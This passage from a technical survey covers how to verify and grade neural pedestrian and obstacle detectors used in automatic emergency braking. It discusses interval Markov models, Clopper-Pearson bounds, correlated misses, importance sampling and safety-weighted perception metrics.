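All these contracts are based on sampled outputs. The alternative is to prove an error bound for the network directly. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) does this for a small network that estimates a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle on a road. Earlier proofs had shown only that a network's output stays stable when an image changes slightly, which does not guarantee that the output is correct.

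Their algorithm, Tiler, divides the possible camera positions into small tiles. For each tile it computes the range of grey values that every pixel can take, and an optimization program finds the smallest and largest output $l'$ and $u'$ that the network can produce for any image within those ranges. If the true value in the tile lies between $l$ and $u$, the error is at most

$$\max(u'-l,\;u-l')$$

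This holds for every image the modelled camera can take. The proven upper bound on the offset error was 12.66 units, or roughly 63 cm at the scale Yang and Rinard suggest. Sampling had already found an error of 9.12 units, so the bound was not very loose. For 99% of the positions, the bound was below 2.65 units, or about 13 cm. A reachability analysis could use these bounds directly as state-dependent margins with proven conformance.

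The computation took 15 hours on 40 processors, even though the scene was simple. The images had 32 × 32 pixels and showed a flat road with three painted lines and an empty sky. Only two quantities varied, which gave 960,000 tiles with four optimization problems each. Adding a third quantity with 100 steps, such as the height of the sun, would increase the time to about two months. Solvers may have improved since 2019, but the number of tiles still grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

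In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues connect such output ranges to the controller. They assume a limited disturbance of the current image, bound the resulting error in the estimated state, and compute the reachable set over a short horizon. Their main assumption is that the network is exactly right on the undisturbed image, which cannot be taken for granted with a pedestrian detector. They note that the same analysis over all possible images is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, and that the methods they cite handle only small and simple networks.

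Even with faster solvers, Tiler would need a formula for the grey value of every pixel, which exists for painted lines on a flat road but not for people in winter coats. In late 2025, Geng and colleagues still considered it infeasible to apply reachability analysis directly to neural perception because there was no usable model of what the sensor records. In their Mountain Car study, the reachability tool directly analysed the controller, which was also a neural network, with two layers of 16 neurons. The proof replaced the network that read the 400 × 600 pixel images with a margin derived from 1,500 recorded runs.

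## Bounding the probability of a collision

To account for pedestrians whom the detector may miss in every frame, an engineer needs a model that assigns a probability to each perception output. The analysis then gives a bound on the probability of a collision instead of a yes-or-no answer.

### Confusion matrices in a Markov chain

The older practice starts from a confusion matrix, a table most teams already have, which counts how often a network gave each possible output for each true state. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

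In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues built such a chain for TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of their 11,108 test images, and the network classified the heading correctly in 4,748 of those. The chain therefore outputs "straight" with probability 0.675 whenever the aircraft in the model is heading straight. PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a given state in such a model, took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. For cars, Cleaveland and colleagues point to earlier work by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in which the confusion matrix varies with the distance to the object.

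These frequencies can make a system look safer than it is, because each is estimated from a limited number of images. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians at a certain distance and the team has 50 images taken at that distance. There is a 36% chance that the detector finds all 50 pedestrians, in which case the matrix contains a zero and the model assumes the detector never misses anyone at that distance. Smaller errors also matter, because a collision usually takes several misses. If the true miss rate is twice the estimate and misses are independent, three misses in a row are eight times as probable as in the model, and six in a row are 64 times.

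TaxiNet's matrix has zeros of this kind. In 2,101 images of an aircraft turned to one side, the network never classified the aircraft as turned to the other. A true error rate of up to 0.18% is still plausible from this sample, but the chain sets the rate to zero. In the model, this mistake would cause an immediate failure if the network also placed the aircraft on the centre line.

Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their point estimates could be wrong by any amount, and they also tried confidence intervals. Their tool could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They left out every transition that had not occurred in the data, although intervals matter most for those transitions.

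### Intervals instead of frequencies

Cleaveland and colleagues replace each frequency with an interval that should contain the true detection probability at every distance in a bin. They then compute the worst result possible for values within these intervals.

The first step is to divide the distance to the obstacle into bins. For each bin, they count the $k$ detections in its $n$ images and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval $[\underline p,\overline p]$. At the lower end of this interval, $k$ or more detections would have a probability of only $\alpha/2$. At the upper end, the same is true of $k$ or fewer:

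$$P(X\ge k\mid n,\underline p)=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad P(X\le k\mid n,\overline p)=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

For 50 detections in 50 images and $\alpha=5\%$, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate runs from 92.9% to 100%, so the zero misses in the confusion matrix are consistent with a miss rate of up to 7.1%. Some other formulas give narrower intervals, but these can contain the true rate less often than the stated confidence level. Clopper-Pearson intervals always achieve at least that level if the images are independent.

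A Bonferroni correction then divides the allowed error among the bins. If the whole model may be wrong with probability $\alpha_{MC}$ and there are $|S|$ bins, each bin gets $\alpha=\alpha_{MC}/|S|$. With $\alpha_{MC}=5\%$ and 25 bins, each interval needs 99.8% confidence.

So far, each interval covers only the average detection probability in its bin, and a detector usually does worse at the far end than at the near end. The next step therefore widens the interval. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve $LR(x)$, which is S-shaped, to all the data and take its change within the bin:

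$$\delta_s=\max_{x\in s}LR(x)-\min_{x\in s}LR(x)$$

The interval becomes $[\underline p-\delta_s,\ \overline p+\delta_s]$. If the true detection probability varies no more across the bin than the fitted curve does, its lowest and highest values in the bin are both within $\delta_s$ of the average, because the average lies between them.

The last step combines these intervals with a model of the controller and the car. The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). It differs from a Markov chain in two ways: it gives an interval for each probability, and it can leave open which state comes next. The braking model needs the second feature because it also works with cells. If a car is between 20 and 21 m from the obstacle and covers 1.4 m per step, its next cell may be 18 to 19 m or 19 to 20 m, and the model allows both. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability of stopping safely from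 cell $s$. In essence, the model checker computes

$$V(s)=\min_{p\in[p_{lo},p_{hi}]}\Big(p\min_{s'\in S_1(s)}V(s')+(1-p)\min_{s'\in S_0(s)}V(s')\Big)$$

where $[p_{lo},p_{hi}]$ is the widened interval, $S_1(s)$ contains the cells that the car may reach after a detection, and $S_0(s)$ those it may reach after a miss. $V$ is 1 once the car has stopped in time and 0 after a collision. Replacing each minimum with a maximum gives the highest probability. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of safety lies between the two with confidence of at least $1-\alpha_{MC}$.

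Even moderate intervals can leave a wide range of collision probabilities. The car from the earlier examples drives at 50 km/h and gets six frames between 25 m and its stopping limit. Suppose that one detection triggers full braking to a standstill, and that the detection probability lies between 0.60 and 0.80 in the first two frames, between 0.70 and 0.86 in the next two, and between 0.80 and 0.92 in the last two. The probability of missing the pedestrian all six times is then at least $(0.20\times0.14\times0.08)^2\approx0.000005$ and at most $(0.40\times0.30\times0.20)^2\approx0.0006$, over a hundred times as high.

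### Choosing the width of the bins

Cleaveland and colleagues first tested the method on a synthetic detector whose true detection probabilities they knew:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.1(x-35)}}$$

This detector finds the obstacle half the time at 35 m, and less often as the distance increases. Across a bin from 30 to 40 m, the detection probability falls from 0.62 to 0.38, so the widening adds about 0.24 on each side. In a bin from 34 to 36 m, the widening adds only 0.05.

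But a narrower bin contains fewer images and gets a smaller share of the error budget, which makes its Clopper-Pearson interval wider. Suppose a team has 1,000 images spread evenly over distances from 0 to 50 m and wants 95% confidence for the whole model. If the detector finds the obstacle in half of the images in the bin around 35 m, the intervals for that bin are:

| Bin width | Images in the bin | Confidence per bin | Clopper-Pearson interval | Widening | Final interval |
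|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 200 | 99% | 0.41–0.59 | 0.24 | 0.16–0.84 |
| 2 m | 40 | 99.8% | 0.26–0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21–0.79 |
| 0.5 m | 10 | 99.95% | 0.07–0.93 | 0.01 | 0.05–0.95 |

Of these three widths, 2 m gives the tightest final interval, but none of the intervals is tight enough to be very useful. With more images, the best width would be smaller. Narrower bins also add states to the model, which makes it slower to check.

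### The braking test

In the test, a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 50 m away and must stay more than 5 m from it. The car uses the braking rule described at the start, which chooses between light and full braking based on the time to collision and a warning index. The rule has no memory, so the car does not brake in any step where the detector reports nothing.

Cleaveland and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones. A method counts as conservative here if its range of safety probabilities contains the probability observed in test runs:

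| Method | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies only | similar to the next row, with narrower ranges | never conservative |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals without widening | conservative only for very narrow bins | conservative only for narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve | almost exact | not conservative for narrow bins |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals with widening | conservative for all bin widths | conservative for all bin widths |

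The logistic curve did so well on the synthetic detector because that detector's true curve is logistic. The full method gave very wide ranges for wide bins. Its range still contained the observed probability with only 70% of the widening, so this test didn't require the full amount.

For the second test, they used a version of the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 images with known distances from 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of 500 further runs with the braking rule switched on, which puts the true collision probability between 62 and 70% at 95% confidence.

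This rate is probably high partly because the rule has no memory. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s can stop in 25 m, so it could begin full braking as late as 30 m from the obstacle. But if the detector finds the obstacle in only half of the frames, the car brakes half of the time. A rule that keeps braking after a detection would do much better. The test therefore shows that the method works for a system that usually fails, but it provides little evidence about the collision probabilities that matter for a production system, which are far below 1%.

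### What the fitted curve can hide

The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their case studies and leave the theory to future work. Their results show that the assumption needs checking, because the logistic curve's confidence intervals failed in CARLA, so YOLO11's true curve is evidently not quite logistic. The widening uses only the change in the curve, so it still works if the curve is too high or too low everywhere, but not if it is too flat.

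A logistic curve of distance alone either rises throughout or falls throughout, so it cannot show a local dip. Suppose the curve falls from 0.95 to 0.92 between 10 and 15 m, which gives a widening of 0.03, but the true probability is 0.94 in most of this bin and only 0.60 between 12 and 13 m. The average is 0.87, so even with unlimited data the widened interval would start at 0.84, far above the true minimum. An engineer can look for such dips by comparing the curve with frequencies in much narrower bins, if there are enough images. The CARLA data contain roughly 860 images per metre.

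However, those images are not independent, because they are neighbouring video frames. A 5 m bin contains eight or nine of them from each run, so the correct interval may be up to three times as wide. The calibration runs also used a constant speed of 6 m/s, while the test began at 20 m/s. Applying the model to the test assumes that neither speed nor the nose-down tilt of a braking car affects detection.

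### Misses that come in runs

The more serious assumption is that the detection probability depends only on the current state, so that at a given distance and speed, a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Real misses tend to come in runs because successive frames are nearly identical.

The earlier example with a miss rate of 20% covered only the two extremes: independent misses, and pedestrians whom the detector never sees. For the cases in between, let $r$ be the probability that another miss follows a miss (the values below are illustrations, not measurements). The probability that $k$ given frames in a row are all misses is then $0.2\,r^{k-1}$:

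| Probability $r$ of another miss | Three misses in a row | Six misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent) | 0.8% | 0.0064% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 6.6% |
| 0.95 | 18% | 15% |

The intervals in an IMDP do not account for this. If the interval for the miss rate extends to 30%, the model bounds the probability of six misses in a row at $0.3^6\approx0.07\%$. With $r=0.5$, the true probability is almost nine times that bound.

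Assuming that misses are independent between frames can also produce a very low bound from very little data. Suppose a team photographs 150 different pedestrians, 50 in each of three distance bins, and the detector finds them all. At 95% confidence for the whole model, the miss rate in each bin is at most 9.1% (ignoring the widening). For six frames, the model then gives a collision probability of at most $0.091^6$, or about 6 in 10 million. But a sample of 150 pedestrians is too small to show that the detector would miss fewer than one pedestrian in a million in every frame. Without the independence assumption, the sample shows only that the share of such pedestrians is probably below about 2%.

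The YOLO11 test included real correlation because the detector processed successive images from each braking run, and the method's range still contained the observed probability of a crash. But two thirds of the runs ended in a crash, and correlation affects the result much less in that case than when a crash requires a rare series of misses.

Păsăreanu and colleagues' model makes the same independence assumption about a safety mechanism. A check on the network rejects 17.9% of images. After each rejection the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But if a low sun causes the first rejection, the next nine pictures will probably be rejected too.

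An engineer can add the detector's last output to the state and count separately how often a miss follows a miss. This accounts for short-term dependence between frames, but not for a cause that persists for the whole approach. Suppose 2% of pedestrians wear clothing that makes the detector miss them in 95% of frames, and it misses everyone else in 1% of frames. The overall miss rate is 2.9%. The probability of six misses in a row is 1.5%, but assuming independence gives 6 in 10 billion. A model that includes the previous frame's output gives 0.3%, which is five times too low.

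Counting whole approaches avoids the assumption about frames. If the detector finds the pedestrian in time on every one of 500 independent approaches, the probability of a complete miss is below 0.6% at 95% confidence. But a bound of one in a million would require about three million approaches without a complete miss.

### A separate model for each environment

When the team knows what causes a run of misses, it can build a separate model for that condition. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this with TaxiNet by dividing the images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. For dark images in which the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network's output was a turn to one particular side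 621 times and the correct state 499 times.

They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, with 20 steps in each light condition. The aircraft starts on the centre line and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the figures are for the worst start that this allows:

| Light in the first and second half | Probability of failure |
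|---|---|
| bright, bright | 3.0% |
| bright, dark | 32.3% |
| dark, bright | 36.8% |
| dark, dark | 55.1% |
| one model from all images | 30.7% |

The model built from all images effectively resamples the lighting at every step, although real lighting does not change several times a second. Its result is ten times the correct value for a bright taxiway and slightly more than half the correct value for a dark one.

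The calculation reduces each scenario to a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. The vector contains the probability of failure from each starting state, and the matrix gives the probabilities of the states in which the scenario ends without a failure. Two scenarios in succession again form such a pair:

$$(A_1,b_1)\,;\,(A_2,b_2)=(A_1A_2,\ b_1+A_1b_2)$$

Once the pairs are computed, which took 80 seconds for TaxiNet, an engineer can evaluate any sequence of conditions almost instantly. Watson and colleagues also give a rule for sequences whose order isn't known in advance. Suppose that any scenario starting from a distribution with a certain property fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ and ends in a distribution with the same property. Then $k$ scenarios in any order fail with probability at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. For ten scenarios with $\epsilon=1\%$, the bound is 9.6%.

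For AEB, the division by condition is the most useful part, because a single approach to a pedestrian usually takes place in one kind of light. But Watson and colleagues return to plain frequencies without confidence intervals, and dividing the images leaves fewer for estimating each frequency. Clopper-Pearson intervals can be used in the same scheme if the error budget also covers the added conditions. With 25 distance bins, two light levels and four kinds of weather, the scheme has 200 intervals, each of which needs a confidence of 99.975%.

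### Checking the guarantee in a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to test whether a car's verification result from one city holds in another. They build an IMDP with Clopper-Pearson intervals from data in the old environment and then, without building a new model, check whether the detector's behaviour in the new environment falls inside those intervals.

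For each state, they count the perception outputs in the new data and add one to each count, which treats all sets of output probabilities as equally plausible before seeing the data. The resulting counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each set is given the new data. They draw many sets from this distribution, and the share that falls within the old intervals is the confidence that the old model still covers this state.

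The guarantee therefore has two levels. With confidence $1-\gamma$, the old model covers the new environment, and if it does, the system is safe with a probability of at least $1-\beta$. Wider intervals are more likely to cover a new environment, but they also let the model checker choose worse values, which lowers the guaranteed probability of safety.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. The confidence was between 65 and 78% for new data from the original environment, and zero for ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates. This separates the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. The smallest reduced the success rate from 100% to about 50%, and Peper and colleagues excluded smaller ones because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the old model. A car maker would mostly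 need to detect smaller shifts, such as a rise in the miss rate from 2 to 4%.

These confidence figures are medians over all states. Peper and colleagues prefer the median because states with little new data produce very low values, making the minimum uninformative. For emergency braking, the median is a poor choice. If the model has fifty bins of 1 m, the outcome may depend on the nine between 16 and 25 m, and the detector could fail in all nine without affecting the median. It would be better to take the minimum over the states that decide the outcome and to collect enough new data there. Peper and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work, which is to concentrate the check on the states with the most probability in the verification.

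The size of the cells also has a large effect on the guarantee. In a small comparison with the same system and detector, halving the cell width from 1.0 to 0.5 units raised the guaranteed success probability from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low guarantee may therefore result from a coarse model rather than a bad detector. The main results for 0.5-unit cells, at the same confidence, are between 69% and 84%, so the comparison presumably used different settings. A second experiment, on the Mountain Car benchmark with camera images, gave a guarantee of 99.91%, but for starting positions only a few steps from the goal.

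### Simulating rare collisions

Simulation can estimate the probability of a collision without using cells. The engineer replaces the camera and the detector with a perception error model, which takes a few facts about the scene and returns the probability that the real detector finds the object. In every frame, the simulator uses this probability to draw at random whether the object is detected. The estimate is the share of runs that end in a collision.

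Plain simulation is sufficient when crashes are not too rare. Karjol and Alawneh (2026), in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty*, simulate braking with random values for speed, road friction, slope, vehicle mass and air resistance. At around 108 km/h, the mean stopping distance is 79.2 m. A car that starts to brake at that distance from a stationary vehicle still hits it in about 47% of cases. To lower this to 1%, the car must start to brake 111.1 m away. An embedded automotive computer can run about 25,000 such simulations in 530 milliseconds. But the simulations begin when the brakes are applied, so they leave out perception errors.

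With 25,000 runs and a collision probability of 1%, about 250 runs end in a collision, and the estimate has a relative error of about 6%. If the probability is one in a million, there will most likely be no collisions. The relative error of an estimate from $N$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$ for a collision probability $\mu$, so estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1% takes ten billion runs.

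Importance sampling makes misses more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If $p$ is the probability of each perception output under the error model and $q$ the probability used in the simulation, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\text{run } i \text{ crashes}\}\prod_t\frac{p(z_{i,t})}{q(z_{i,t})}$$

where $z_{i,t}$ is the output in frame $t$ of run $i$. Suppose a crash takes six misses in a row and the miss rate is 1%, which makes the true probability $10^{-12}$. An engineer simulates with a miss rate of 90%, and 53% of the runs crash. Each crash counts only $(0.01/0.9)^6\approx1.9\times10^{-12}$, and the average is $10^{-12}$ again, after perhaps a hundred runs instead of trillions.

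Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, apply this to a braking system in CARLA. Their error model is a small neural network that imitates a YOLOv3 detector trained on KITTI, a set of real traffic images. They trained the network on the type, position, rotation and occlusion of 37,498 labelled obstacles. Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the error model assigns the higher detection probability to the one it found in about 78% of cases, compared with 69% for a logistic regression and 50% for guessing.

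In the test, the car follows another at 70 km/h with a gap of 15 m. The car in front brakes abruptly, and the following car brakes if it detects an obstacle within 10 m. A gap below 2 m counts as a crash. A second small network sets the detection probability for the simulation according to the gap. After each stage of 100 runs, they retrain it on the most dangerous runs, so that the next stage produces more runs like them. After ten stages, detection was nearly normal at safe distances and much less likely where a miss would cause a crash. A final 100 runs gave the estimate:

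| Sampling | Runs for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated probability (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection probability fixed at 50% | 100 | 77 | $2.6\times10^{-48}$ ($0.5\times10^{-48}$) |
| Detection probability fixed at 50% | 1,000 | 748 | $4.8\times10^{-44}$ ($2.2\times10^{-44}$) |
| Adaptive | 100, after 1,000 for training | 52 | $5.0\times10^{-15}$ ($3.8\times10^{-15}$) |

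Plain simulation would need about 200 trillion runs on average to produce one crash, so the saving in runs is enormous. The accuracy of the estimate is harder to judge because nobody can calculate the true probability. The adaptive estimate has a standard error three quarters as large as the estimate, and even a small standard error would not show that an estimate is accurate. With detection fixed at 50% and 100 runs, the standard error is less than a fifth of the estimate, but the estimate is about 33 orders of magnitude below the adaptive one. That sample contains crashes that would almost never happen with the real detection probabilities, and it misses the more typical ones.

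The calculation behind the figure of $5\times10^{-15}$ multiplies the miss probabilities of successive frames, which treats misses as independent once the obstacle's position, type and visibility are known. It would therefore be a mistake to read the figure as the collision probability of a real car. If the detector failed to recognize one vehicle in a million in every frame, that alone would make a crash 200 million times as probable as the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that the error model also ignores weather, time of day and reflections, and cannot produce false positives.

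### When to simulate and when to use a model checker

For a car that approaches a stationary pedestrian, model checking is usually the better choice. Dividing distance into 1 m steps up to 50 m and speed into 0.5 m/s steps up to 50 km/h gives about 1,400 states. If the controller uses the last five detector outputs, there are 32 times as many, or about 45,000, which is probably still manageable. Model checking gives an upper bound on the collision probability with a stated confidence, whereas importance sampling gives an estimate that may be far too low without any warning.

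Simulation is preferable when the scene needs more variables. Adding twenty lateral positions and ten walking speeds for the pedestrian would raise the number of states to about nine million. Even with two state variables, Peper and colleagues name model size as their main limitation. A simulator can also run the production controller, including its tracking and filtering, without anyone translating it into cells.

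Correlated misses are also easier to include in a simulation than in an IMDP. The simulation can sample the pedestrian's clothing or the lighting once per run and keep it fixed, whereas an IMDP needs additional states or a separate model. Both methods need data on how long sequences of misses last, which has to come from recorded approaches because separate labelled images do not show this.

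## Grading perception errors by their effect on braking

Calculating a collision probability requires a model of the whole braking loop. Often a team has a simpler question, such as which of two detectors to buy or which of ten thousand recorded errors to look at first. To answer it, the team needs a grade for each error.

The usual grades, which come from computer vision, include recall, precision and average precision (AP). Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are real, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies. None of these measures accounts for distance or speed. Suppose two detectors each miss 50 of the same 1,000 pedestrians, so both have a recall of 95%. The first misses people at 80 m on the pavement, and the second misses people at 15 m in the lane. At 50 km/h, the misses at 80 m have no effect on what the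 car should do now. At 15 m, the car is already past its stopping limit of 16.2 m, and one more missed frame raises the impact speed from 16 to 23 km/h.

### One safety score for a scene

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, condense everything into one number between 0 and 1. (They first presented the score at a conference in 2020, so it is older than the date suggests.) It starts from two standard quantities:

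$$S_D=\frac12\left[\left(1-\frac{\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}{\text{real objects}}\right)+\text{mean IoU of the matched boxes}\right]$$

A similar score $S_T$ rates tracking, and the result is a weighted sum of the two. Late detection and inaccurate boxes around near objects lower the score. The largest correction applies to missed objects that come closer than a safety distance within 110% of the time the car needs to brake. The frame's score is then multiplied by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, by 0.75 if it risks minor injuries, by 0.5 if it risks serious injuries, and by 0 if death is likely.

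In one scene from KITTI, with speeds raised so that a collision would occur, the detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false detections, so its precision is 100% and its recall 55.6%. Its safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist in the car's path. The safety score can also rank detectors differently from mean AP. Over the KITTI recordings, Faster R-CNN has a higher mean AP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

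The base of the score has a weakness: half of it measures only how accurately the detector boxes the objects it finds. A detector that finds one object in a hundred and outlines it perfectly starts at 0.505. On a simulated motorway, the detector RRC found 4% of the objects and scored 0.19, while YOLOv3 found 23% and scored 0.14. Volk and colleagues say RRC scored higher because it found the most collision-relevant objects. That may be true, but a few accurate boxes would also raise its score.

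Volk and colleagues set the collision factors by judgement. They divided the range into four levels and avoided stricter values so that the score would not drop too fast. The factors do not match the score's verbal classes. If a detector is perfect except for one miss that risks serious injury, the frame scores 0.5, which falls in the class labelled "good, low probability of minor injuries" (0.4 to 0.6).

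Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) rename this class "bad" in *EPSM* but keep the rest of its description. Their score adds lane perception, which matters for AEB because the system has to judge whether someone is in the car's path. They drop the tracking part and the detection time, which they consider too closely correlated with the remaining parts.

Each object gets a criticality $c$ and a severity $I$, both between 0 and 1. For a vehicle on a collision course, the criticality depends on the time to collision:

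$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{3(TTC-2.5)}}$$

This is 0.99 at 1 s and 0.01 at 4 s. A pedestrian gets a criticality of 1 if the car is within the distance that the pedestrian walks in 4 s. This distance is zero for someone standing still, so presumably the formula for vehicles applies to pedestrians as well. The severity comes from regressions on accident data. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, they give an 80% probability of death or serious injury, which corresponds to a severity of 0.64.

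The object score weights the worst miss by 16 and the second worst by 4:

$$S_{obj}=1-\frac{16w_0+4w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n}{16c_0+4c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}$$

Here $w=c\,I$ for a missed object and, by implication, 0 for a detected one. If the 40-year-old is the only critical object and the detector misses him, the score is 0.36, or "very bad". If the detector misses him but finds seven other people in equally critical positions, the score rises to 0.605, or "good, low risk of bodywork damage", even though the car still hits him at the same speed.

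A power mean then combines the object score with a lane score:

$$S_p=1-\left(\frac{(1-S_{obj})^5+(1-S_{lane})^5}{2}\right)^{1/5}$$

The fifth power makes the worse of the object and lane scores dominate the result. If the object score is 0, the result is only 0.13 even with perfect lane perception. A final adjustment lowers the result if a missed object is inside a wrongly detected lane, and raises it slightly if the lane is detected correctly and the missed object is in the next lane.

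The test used 159 simulated scenarios that end in a collision. In one of them, a car approaches from the left and the detector never reports it. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all scenarios, the mean F1 score was 0.974 and the mean combined safety score was 0.552. The errors came from statistical models of a detector, so the test confirms that the score responds to a missed collision partner, but not that it ranks real detectors correctly. Gamerdinger and colleagues report that they chose the exponent 5 after extensive ablation studies, but give no such basis for the weights 16 and 4.

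### How hard the car would have to brake or steer

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units. For every frame in which the detector misses an object, they calculate the constant braking that would still prevent a collision. For an object at constant speed this is

$$a=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t_{react})}$$

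where $R$ is the distance, $\Delta v$ the closing speed and $t_{react}$ a delay of 0.3 s. (If the object itself brakes or accelerates, they solve the equations of motion numerically.) The largest value during the miss is the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR), capped at 10 m/s². A miss counts as critical from 4 m/s².

For false alarms they use False Speed Reduction (FSR), which is the average braking demand multiplied by the time for which the phantom persists. It counts as critical from 2.5 m/s. The third measure applies to both kinds of error. Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the sideways acceleration that the car would need to steer past the object:

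$$LEA=\frac{2\,|\Delta y|}{(t_{coll}-t_{react})^2}$$

where $\Delta y$ is the sideways distance that the car still has to gain and $t_{coll}$ the time until the predicted collision. The cap is 5 m/s², and values from 2 m/s² are critical.

The following table grades six hypothetical single-frame misses for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car is 1.8 m wide and the pedestrian 0.5 m, so with the half-metre safety margin that Kaul and colleagues use, their centres must pass at least 1.65 m apart. The collision time is the distance divided by the speed.

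| Missed pedestrian | MDR (m/s²) | LEA (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m ahead, middle of the lane | 8.9 | 5.0 (cap) |
| 15 m ahead, on the pavement, 3 m to the side | 8.9 | 0 |
| 18 m ahead, 1.5 m to the side | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| 25 m ahead, 3 m to the side, walking into the lane at 1.5 m/s | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 40 m ahead, middle of the lane | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 80 m ahead, on the pavement, 4 m to the side | 1.3 | 0 |

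Recall weights all six errors equally. MDR separates the first from the last, but it gives the same score to the pedestrian on the pavement at 15 m and the one in the lane, because its formula does not include sideways position. LEA separates those two, but it ranks the pedestrian at 40 m above the one at 18 m, since a car can clear the nearer one by moving 15 cm sideways. AEB brakes and does not steer, so MDR ranks these two better. For AEB, it is sensible to set aside the errors with an LEA of 0 and rank the rest by MDR. This would still set aside someone standing at the kerb, whose LEA is 0 until they step out.

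The same disagreement appears in a recorded scene that Kaul and colleagues analyse. The detector misses three vehicles, one in the car's own lane for 38 frames and two on the opposite side of the road, and all three reach the MDR cap. The LEA for the vehicle in the car's lane is only about 0.5 m/s², in the "safe" class. Kaul and colleagues read this as a trade-off, because a gentle lane change would avoid a collision that braking could hardly prevent.

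FSR ranks false alarms in a way that suits a planner for ordinary driving better than AEB. In the same scene, a phantom that lasts 24 frames with a mean demand of 1.46 m/s² gets an FSR of 17.5 m/s, while another that lasts three frames with a demand of 6.4 m/s² gets 9.5 m/s. AEB would ignore the first and might brake hard for the second. The recorded car never reacts to the phantom, so the demand keeps adding up and FSR is not a literal loss of speed. The worst event in the study reaches 200 m/s, or 720 km/h.

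Before grading, a filter keeps only objects that could collide with the car within 5 s if both accelerate within set limits. The choice of filter affects the results more than the grading formulas do. This one keeps 98% of the missed tracks. About 90% of the critical missed cars in the nuScenes recordings are off the car's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. A stricter filter, which projects each vehicle along a single predicted path, reduces the critical misses from 2,946 to 47.

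Kaul and colleagues reply that comparisons between detectors remain informative because all of them pass through the same filter. This is only partly convincing, because if nine in ten critical misses are irrelevant, a detector's total mostly reflects how many irrelevant vehicles it misses. They also correctly note that the stricter filter can drop collisions that a later manoeuvre would make possible. They recommend the measures for screening and for finding failures worth studying, but not for certification.

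Even with that limit, the comparison reflects how long errors last and how much braking they require, which recall and precision do not. On nuScenes, the tracker AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than the detector CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and required more braking in total (60,242 m/s against 39,955). On the Argoverse 2 recordings, the order reversed. The study covers only cars and trucks, not pedestrians.

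### Counting only the pedestrians within braking distance

A team can also keep the familiar miss rate and restrict it to the people who matter. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, do this for CityPersons, a set of street images from a car's camera. (The paper carries a 2022 copyright, and the networks are of that period.) The usual measure there is the log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-alarm rates between 0.01 and 1 per image:

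$$\exp\left(\frac19\sum_{c}\ln MR(c)\right)$$

where $MR(c)$ is the miss rate at confidence threshold $c$. Researchers normally calculate it on a "reasonable" subset, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

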